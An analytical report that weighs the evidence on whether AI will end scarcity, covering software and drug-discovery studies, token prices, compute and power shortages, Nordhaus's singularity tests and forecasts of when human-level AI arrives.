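A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This seems right, because the input-output tables show how fast an economy could copy itself once machines can do all the work, but not when machines will be able to do it or whether people will let them.

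### Building with single molecules

The molecular nanotechnology that Singularity Utopia expected to make goods free would not need most of this heavy industry. The idea comes largely from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines that would guide reactive molecules into place to build almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves.

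Assemblers would be useless for making ordinary goods if they could not copy themselves. One that placed a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to put together 27 grams of aluminium. But if a single assembler and its copies doubled every day, there would be more than a billion of them after a month, and together they could do the same job in about a week.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued that such machines could not work. He said a chemical reaction involves many atoms, and the fingers needed to control them all would be too fat to fit because they would also be made of atoms. The fingers would be sticky too, so an atom might not come off in the right place. Drexler answered that assemblers would not need a finger for every atom, and that cells already build proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes.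 Smalley replied that biological machinery works in water and can't make things like steel or silicon chips.

Forethought also cites ribosomes as proof that at least some kinds of atomically precise manufacturing are possible. Ribosomes are good evidence for machines that make biological materials, but weak evidence for a machine that could make almost anything. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. An intelligence explosion might change that, but this is too uncertain to assume in a forecast for 2045.

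Assemblers would still need energy. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for turning ore into metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* reports that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, so even a perfect machine could save no more than about half the energy they use. Food offers much more room for improvement. Singularity Utopia's food out of thin air is physically possible, though the electricity to make it would cost money. The food a person eats in a day contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of energy, so making it for eight billion people from air and water would take at least 0.8 terawatts, or 4 per cent of the power people use today. A process that wasted nine tenths of its energy would need 8 terawatts.

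### Metals from asteroids

Asteroids could supply metals without using land on Earth, but selling so much metal would lower its price, so the $95 trillion profit that Singularity Utopia quoted for the asteroid 241 Germania is misleading. For example, a large asteroid mine would probably lower the price of platinum and its related metals, of which miners produce about 500 tonnes a year. Suppose they sell for $40 million a tonne, or $20 billion in all, and the asteroid mine delivers 5,000 tonnes. That cargo would be worth $200 billion at the old price, but only $20 billion if the price had to fall by 90 per cent to attract enough buyers, and $2 billion if it had to fall by 99 per cent.

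Cheaper platinum would be good for everyone who uses it, so the mining company's lost profit would not be a loss to society. But the lower price might leave the company unable to pay for its spacecraft. It would also barely lower the price of bread or housing, which take almost no platinum to produce. Iron, which matters far more for construction, is already plentiful on Earth.

Other deposits are closer. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one region of the Pacific holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, roughly twice the reserves on land, in loose lumps on the seabed. As of 2025, nobody was mining them commercially, mainly because governments had not agreed on the rules. Asteroid mining is much less developed. NASA's OSIRIS-REx took seven years to visit an asteroid near Earth and bring back about 120 grams of material, and 241 Germania is much farther away, between Mars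 and Jupiter.

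## Trials and case studies: how much added intelligence reaches output

Asteroid mines and self-copying factories are still forecasts, but people in software, medicine and materials research have used AI for several years. Their results show how much of the gain in one task reaches a usable product. Software should be the easiest case, because a program needs no ore or building permit and costs almost nothing to copy.

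### A company that doubled its code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

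The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. By this estimate, AI raised output by 46%.

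The comparison removes anything that affected everyone at once, such as the pressure of the target. It can't fully remove the effect of developers choosing when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. Two other methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant by the usual standard, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The evidence for a gain is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size.

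Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But nobody measured how the extra code affected customers.

Checking the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the company handed much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of pull requests afterwards. This is some of the best evidence that a bottleneck can ease quickly, although reversals reveal only the faults that people notice soon, and bad design can take years to cause trouble.

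Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The monthly amount is still small compared with an engineer's salary. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for other companies, because this one set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In code the company had started before 2022, the gain was only about 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

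### From code to downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gain further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. When they applied the same method to two products without AI, they found much smaller effects.

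The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

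The comparison slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost between commits and releases. Agents that work alone can't publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues count their effect on releases as zero. Excluding these agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent instead of 180, while releases still rose by 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues use the effects of autocomplete to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. Their estimate of 0.25 is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues stress that their model is highly simplified. With their values, the weak-link formula implies that releases would rise by less than 10 per cent even if code became unlimited, provided that nothing else improved. Autocomplete alone had already produced about that much. The newer agents did better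 because they also take over later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Further progress therefore depends less on writing more code than on automating the stages that follow.

Even released software is useful only if people want it. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps during their first three months did not rise on iPhones, on Android phones or in the Chrome browser. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. People may also have little time for more apps, however good.

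These findings don't show what happened to the customers of the company that He and colleagues studied. Demirer and colleagues have no data on software that businesses buy or write for themselves. Improvements in that software might save businesses money without appearing in an app store.

A third study shows that AI can do a large share of the work while raising output only slightly. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions (small units of code) in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

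### From protein shapes to a drug

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, is the clearest success of AI in biology so far. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. By 2022, biologists had determined fewer than 200,000 of these shapes in half a century of laboratory work. That year DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million. Two of the scientists behind AlphaFold shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

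A protein's shape still has to be turned into a drug, though. American regulators approved 50 new drugs in 2024, fewer than in 2018, when AlphaFold was new. We shouldn't expect an increase yet, because a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from the choice of a target to the market, according to the review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Trials in people take a median of 8.3 of those years, and only about 7.9 per cent of the drugs that enter them win approval.

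Rentosertib is a good example of what AI can and can't shorten. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes breathing harder. The drug company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to identify the protein TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. *AI Meets IPF*, a paper by the company's scientists, calls it the first AI-designed drug against an AI-identified target to enter a clinical trial.

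Their phase 2a trial assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses. BiopharmaTrend reported that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* adds that side effects were about equally common in all groups. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common treatment-related reasons for stopping.

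This is promising, but the groups averaged fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The next trial will give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient took a dose in September 2026. Insilico Medicine reported that the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase "under favorable conditions", which means 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

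### How AI-designed drugs have fared

As of October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The first approval may come in early 2027, when Takeda, a Japanese drug company, expects a decision on zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that it has tested in nearly 3,000 patients. In one large trial, the pill completely cleared the skin of more than 35 per cent of patients within 16 weeks, over two and a half times the share for an approved rival, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

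Zasocitinib is the strongest medical evidence that AI's gains can extend beyond the laboratory. But the rival pill blocks the same protein, TYK2, so researchers already knew that blocking it helps patients, and AI contributed a better molecule for doing so.

Success rates across AI-designed drugs fit this pattern. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, and phase 2 begins to test whether it works. The review *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 AI-designed molecules (88 per cent) had passed phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with 40 to 65 per cent of drugs in the past. Only about 40 per cent passed phase 2, the same as for other drugs. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs and analyses clinical trials, also found no advantage in phase 2, and too few phase 3 results to analyse. AI apparently helps chemists design safe molecules but does not yet help them choose the right biological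 target.

Even the phase 1 result is uncertain. It rests on only 24 molecules, so by chance alone the true success rate could be anywhere from about 69 to 96 per cent. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues the objection that many of the programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies reported many of the results themselves and use the label "AI-discovered" loosely.

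If the gain in phase 1 is real, it is still worth having. If success in phase 1 rose from one half to 21 in 24 and success rates in later phases stayed the same, the share of drugs that go from first human test to approval would rise from 7.9 to about 14 per cent. Companies would get almost twice as many medicines from the same number of candidates, but each would take as long as before.

### Could simulation replace clinical trials?

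Kurzweil expects simulated trials to replace clinical ones, starting with proteins and working up to the whole body. AlphaFold has largely achieved the first step, at least for the shapes of single proteins. But AI-designed drugs do no better than others in phase 2 trials, which suggests that the rest is far off. To replace those trials, a simulation would have to predict whether blocking a given protein helps patients.

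Insilico Medicine has software for predicting clinical trial outcomes and says it uses this software to improve rentosertib's chances. Even so, it is running a trial in which 320 patients take either the drug or a placebo for a year. Before relying on simulations, regulators would probably want to see them correctly predict the results of many real trials, which would also take years.

In Kurzweil's favour, the success rates reflect older AI, because most of the drugs now in phase 2 trials were designed years ago. A system that understands disease much better might already exist but not yet have affected those rates.

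Amodei's forecast of faster and fewer trials is easier to defend. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, and recruiting them would take less time. But doctors would still have to follow patients for a year to learn whether an improvement in lung function lasts that long. At today's median of 8.3 years, a drug would have to enter human trials by about 2036 to reach patients by 2045.

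### New crystals and a robot chemist

Materials science needs no clinical trials, but turning a predicted material into a useful one still takes a lot of work. GNoME, the Google DeepMind system that Kurzweil credits with finding new compounds, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures in 2023 and classed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. "Stable" means that, according to calculations, the crystal would not break down into other compounds. The calculations don't show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful. By the time DeepMind announced the predictions, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

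The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds were small variations on known materials or contained radioactive elements too rare for ordinary use. A long list of candidates can still help people who know what they are looking for, but its length is a poor measure of how many new materials industry has gained.

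The A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was used for the next step, making predicted compounds. Its software chose recipes, and robots mixed powders, heated them and examined the results with X-rays. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which two metals occupy the same positions at random, whereas the predicted crystals had each metal in its own place. The two structures can look very similar under X-rays. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

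The robots did show that machines can carry out this kind of chemistry without much help. Recognizing a discovery turned out to be harder.

Neither project announced a product for sale in 2023, and new materials usually take years to reach the market. Perovskite solar cells are a useful comparison because Kurzweil's chain starts with better solar materials. Researchers built the first one in 2009, but the British company Oxford PV did not ship its first commercial panels until 2024. Much of the delay came from making the cells last outdoors. At the same speed, a crystal that GNoME predicted in 2023 would go on sale in 2038, leaving little time before 2045 to build enough factories to change the price of energy.

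### From advice to a working hand

AI can also raise output by advising people who do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial, which avoids the problem of choice in the software studies. The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Participants had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks modelled on the production of a virus, with no human guidance.

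Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Language models answer written questions about such work better than many experts, but having them did not make the novices noticeably more likely to complete the tasks.

The result is less negative than it sounds, partly because so few people finished that the trial could detect only a very large effect on the main outcome. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with the models also got further through most of the steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how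 to hold the equipment.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 with the models of that time. Newer models make fewer mistakes and might help more. The results also may not apply to experts, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from good advice.

### Where the conversion was fast

AI's gains have reached the finished product much faster in some fields. In mathematics the product is a proof, and if an AI writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so the check doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but that takes much less work than checking a long proof.

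Some results of this kind save resources directly. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to assign jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. The new method freed an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power. Google could test it on records of past jobs and then install it everywhere without building anything. Intelligence alone increased output, but the gain was small in percentage terms, and a second gain of the same size would be harder to find because there would be less waste left to remove.

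Evidence from a self-driving laboratory is closer to the physical economy. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The best mixture cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40 per cent. These are the companies' own results, and a recipe for one protein may not work as well for others. Even so, AI had lowered the cost of making a physical substance within months, as would be expected if greater intelligence leads to abundance.

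The robots could test so many mixtures because each one needs only a drop of liquid and gives a result within hours. Researchers could probably repeat this success with enzymes, paints or battery fluids, at least for properties that show up quickly. It would be much harder with solar panels, which have to last 25 years. Engineers can age a panel faster with heat and damp, but they need panels that have spent years outdoors to check that the effects are the same.

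## What the economy of 2025 and 2026 shows

Cheaper proteins and freed-up computers are gains for single companies. The wider economy is a bigger test of the thesis, because one form of intelligence has already become much cheaper. If a shortage of intelligence were the main limit on production, its falling price should start to lower other prices and raise output. That has not visibly happened yet. AI has most clearly affected the prices of memory chips and power, which have risen.

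### The price of a token

Businesses mostly buy AI output by the token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, halving every six to eight months. Prices within a given class of model fall more slowly, halving every 1.1 years for the cheapest class and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Much of the 600-fold fall therefore presumably comes from companies adding cheaper classes.

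These figures don't account for quality. To do so, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given test score. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 answered 53 per cent correctly for 12 cents per million tokens, about 310 times less. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year on average. But each question has four possible answers, so 33 per cent is only a little better than guessing. For other tests and scores, the price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI warns that they may not last.

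In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured prices across the whole market rather than only the cheapest offers, using 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Official statistics usually follow each product's own price from month to month. By that method, AI became only about 7 per cent cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, and instead sell a more capable successor for a similar amount. Zhu therefore combined thousands of test scores into one scale of ability and estimated the price of a fixed level of ability in each month, which fell by about 40 per cent a year.

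The 40 per cent estimate is uncertain. Six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones show signs that models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the gaps between them, which slows the estimated fall. Across Zhu's main versions, the fall ranges from 29 to 59 per cent a year. Nearly all of the fall came in 2025, when companies released a few cheap and capable models. Zhu's main index did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

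### The cost of a finished task

People who use AI want a finished task, such as a working program or a correct proof, and the tokens are only an input:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens per attempt, so an attempt costs 2 cents. A new model costs $5 per million tokens but uses 20,000 per attempt because it writes out long chains of reasoning, so an attempt costs 10 cents. An attempt now costs five times as much, even though the price per token has halved. But if the old model succeeds once in 20 attempts and the new one nine times in ten, the average cost of a success falls from 40 cents to about 11 cents.

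Zhu could not tell which of these effects has been stronger. Zhu estimated that the cost of a task of fixed quality rose by 36 per cent a year, more than doubled or fell by 38 per cent, depending on the method and the months covered. None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from no change. The data are poor because the only measurements of each model's token use date from summer 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same numbers for earlier months.

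Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate in *The plunging price of thought* (Epoch AI, 2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. They used the cheapest combination of model, amount of reasoning and token budget that reached each level. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest choice in their study, so the two results don't contradict each other.

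| What the study prices | Source | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own tokens | Zhu | 7% |
| Tokens of a fixed ability, across all models on sale | Zhu | 40% |
| Tokens from the cheapest model with a given test score | Epoch AI | 89% to 99.9% |
| Running a model at a given test performance | Gundlach and colleagues | 80% to 90% |
| The cheapest way to complete tasks at a given level | Emberson and Roodman | 92% |
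| A completed task, across all models on sale | Zhu | Not established |

Much of the difference comes from which buyer's costs a study measures. Someone whose task was already possible two years ago can switch to the cheapest model that can do it, while someone who always wants the best model pays about as much per token as before and may use more tokens. The difficulty of the task also matters. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

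AI may be improving mainly because people spend more on each answer. Ord has argued that recent training methods help largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which makes every use more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability soon falls. A test by Redwood Research supports Epoch AI's view. It counted only tasks that AI completed for less than a set fraction of the cost of a person doing them, and tried limits from 1/4 down to 1/32. Even the strictest limits barely slowed the growth in the length of tasks that AI can handle.

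### Shortages of chips and power

Machine intelligence has become cheaper, but it has remained scarce enough that companies have rationed it with quotas. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic responded by making subscribers' sessions use up their limits faster at busy times, and how OpenAI responded by starting to close its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant surged to four million a week.

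Greater efficiency can increase the demand for inputs, as Jevons observed when better steam engines led English industry to burn more coal. If a task needs a quarter of the computing it used to, but people find ten times as many tasks worth doing, they need two and a half times as many chips. So far, use has grown faster than efficiency, and spending on AI data centres and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

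The shortage has spread to ordinary computers through memory. AI chips need a fast kind of memory made by the same few manufacturers that supply memory for laptops and phones. In December 2025 one of them, Micron, announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers to supply larger customers. Shop prices for computer memory more than doubled between autumn 2025 and early 2026. By May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that share, a better processor design that cost nothing to make would cut component costs by only about a third, while a doubling of memory prices would raise them by about two thirds.

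Electricity supply takes even longer to expand. New American power plants have typically started operating about five years after their developers requested a grid connection. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power companies promise to have enough capacity for times of peak demand. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 and $270 the next year. For the year beginning in June 2027, it reached $333, the most the rules allowed. If its supplier passed on the full cost, a household whose demand peaks at 2 kilowatts would pay $20 a month at that price, compared with less than $2 at the 2024 price.

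Expected demand from data centres is a major reason for PJM's prices, but it explains much less of the rise in power bills elsewhere. American consumers paid nearly 7 per cent more for electricity in December 2025 than a year earlier, while prices in general rose by less than 3 per cent. Utilities were also replacing old lines, repairing storm damage and paying more for gas. Where a grid has spare capacity, a new data centre can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the wires. The country is mainly short of capacity at particular places and times, not of energy overall. Its electricity generation is growing only slightly faster than usual, and its total energy use at about the average rate.

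Simon would have expected high prices to bring new supply, and they are doing so. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, calls the shortage of computing temporary, citing rapid gains in efficiency and the trillion dollars or more of data centres on the way. He also notes that the shortage in early 2026 came from sudden demand for one use, writing software. But if AI became as useful for accounting or engineering, demand might jump again before the new capacity was ready, and the shortage could last.

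Spending can't keep growing quickly for long unless the economy grows faster. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion, it would exceed today's world output in seven years. Epoch AI also concludes that building computers faster than at present would require dramatic economic changes. Cheap intelligence would then have to raise output in general, for instance by making power stations cheaper to build, before the supply of intelligence could grow much faster.

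### Productivity, growth and adoption

AI has already added to economic growth, mostly through construction and equipment purchases. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates, according to Epoch AI, that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 per cent of the total. That is more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. But this figure measures spending on building AI, and would be just as high if the data centres turned out to be useless. Some of the equipment was also imported, and imports are subtracted elsewhere in the calculation of GDP.

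If AI were helping people produce more, productivity should rise. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows American data for signs of explosive growth. Its July 2026 update found that neither output per hour nor the combined productivity of labour and capital had departed from recent levels, and that output was growing at about its historical average rate.

This rules out an explosion in progress, since growth of 20 per cent would be obvious within months, but it is weak evidence for or against a modest gain. Suppose that productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.7 points a year, and a lasting gain of that size would take about eight years of data to distinguish from chance. A gain of less than 0.1 points, which is Acemoglu's estimate, would take at least 400 years.

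Some of the gain may also be missing from the statistics. Zhu notes that the American consumer price index tracks the price of each software product separately, the method that missed most of the fall in AI prices. If AI services made up half a per cent of national spending and the index missed a 40 per cent fall in their price, measured growth would be about a quarter of a point too low. But businesses buy much of this AI to make other products, and any savings there should already appear in the statistics for those products.

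It isn't clear how quickly AI use is spreading. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that the share of people using generative AI at work is still rising towards 50 per cent in surveys by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming, but falling in a survey by Hartley and colleagues. American firms are ahead of firms in other countries in adoption but expect to use little more AI than they already do, while firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expect an increase. These surveys count someone who occasionally asks AI to rewrite an email as a user, so adoption can be high even if the effect on output is small.

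### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), a draft of an article published in 2021, had already proposed a way to look for larger changes. The cost of computing had fallen by 53 per cent a year since 1940 without accelerating growth. William Nordhaus's explanation was that the economy "does not run on bits alone". To calculate how far away a singularity might be, he defined it as growth of more than 20 per cent a year.

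Growth might speed up if people spent a growing share of their money on whatever was improving fastest. Nordhaus tested this with data on 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Telecommunications, computers and similar goods gained a larger share, but they were too small to change the result.

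Nordhaus simulated production in an economy where capital becomes 10 per cent more effective every year and replaces labour fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1.25). Growth stays ordinary for decades, then takes off after about 70 years. He used the model to derive six tests for whether a takeoff is approaching. The table compares his results with those of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which keeps three of the tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity use.

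| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous, since σ is close to 1 | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but about a century from the threshold | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
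| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes, but over a century from the threshold | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics miss growing productivity gains | No | Not yet tracked |

Of the Lab's 12 indicators, two show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and the other six are neutral. The Lab concludes that there is currently no decisive evidence.

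Even the strong results may have little to do with recent AI. The Lab rates each indicator by comparing its latest value with the range that would be likely if the trend had stopped in 2010. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets were both rising long before ChatGPT, and they got the top rating because they kept rising. The Lab chose this method because a long trend towards capital could itself be part of a transformation. The tracker therefore measures how much the economy has changed since 2010 better than it measures AI's effect since 2022.

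Nordhaus's century-long forecasts are also less reassuring than they look, because in his own model the timing depends on how fast capital improves. He extended the recent rise in capital's share of income, about half a percentage point a year, in a straight line until it reached 80 per cent around 2100. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 per cent, the ratio of capital's income to labour's has to rise sixfold. At his σ of 1.25, this requires effective capital per worker to grow roughly 7,800-fold. That would take about 80 years at 12 per cent growth a year, but 13 years if effective capital per worker doubled every year.

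AI software may well be improving that fast, but most capital consists of buildings, vehicles and machinery, which are improving more slowly. If σ is below 1, no singularity follows however fast capital improves. Nordhaus's estimate of σ, which is near 1, includes the effect of machines taking over tasks from people, while Jones and Tonetti's estimate of 0.3 does not. That process is the most important one for AI, and data from before 2015 can't show how far it will go.

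### Evidence from one pilot

Early data can't show what systems far beyond today's would do, because those systems might replace people in a job altogether instead of helping them with it. In Nordhaus's example, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft's crew shrinks from two pilots to one. When it shrinks from one to none, the number of flights no longer depends on how many people can fly, a change that statistics from one-pilot planes would not reveal.

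Most of today's AI is at the earlier stage, because it speeds up parts of office jobs while people check the results. Steam-powered factories adopted electricity in a similar way. For decades, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. The big productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. An economist who judged electric power by the productivity figures for 1900 would have badly underestimated it.

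The same uncertainty applies to optimistic forecasts. Epoch AI calculates that the computers now under construction could run more AI agents than the United States has workers, but asks whether there will be enough work for them. Agents that can only write software will soon face the same shortage of reviewers and users that has held back releases. If they can also run building sites through robots, that would take more robots than any factory yet produces.

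## What experts, forecasters and markets expect

Economic data from 2026 can't show what much more capable AI would do, so people turn to forecasts. Hardly anyone has asked experts when scarcity will end. Surveys cover when machines will reach some level of ability or how fast the economy will grow, and interest rates give a rough idea of what investors expect.

### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, published its latest in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 responses were usable. AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better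 and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

The same researchers gave 2098 as the date by which machines could do every occupation, which is hard to reconcile with their much earlier date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. AI Impacts does not know why the two dates are so far apart.

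AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range. It calculates that researchers gave full automation a 20 per cent chance of becoming possible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. That implies less than a 20 per cent chance by 2045, though the latest answers would probably make the 2048 and 2103 dates earlier.

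The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results and defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, said 2047. Half of the experts' 80 per cent falls by 2050, so their answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance of such agreement by then.

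Predicting what a panel will agree on is also different from predicting what will happen. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the same panel, corrected its account of an earlier question. The average expert expected 23 per cent of panelists to say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", which the institute had at first presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But someone could be sure that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23 per cent of a panel to say that it was.

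Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit them, give earlier dates. O'Neill and colleagues note that in 2020 the site's median forecast for the first "general AI system" was 2062, and that in April 2026 it was 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car.

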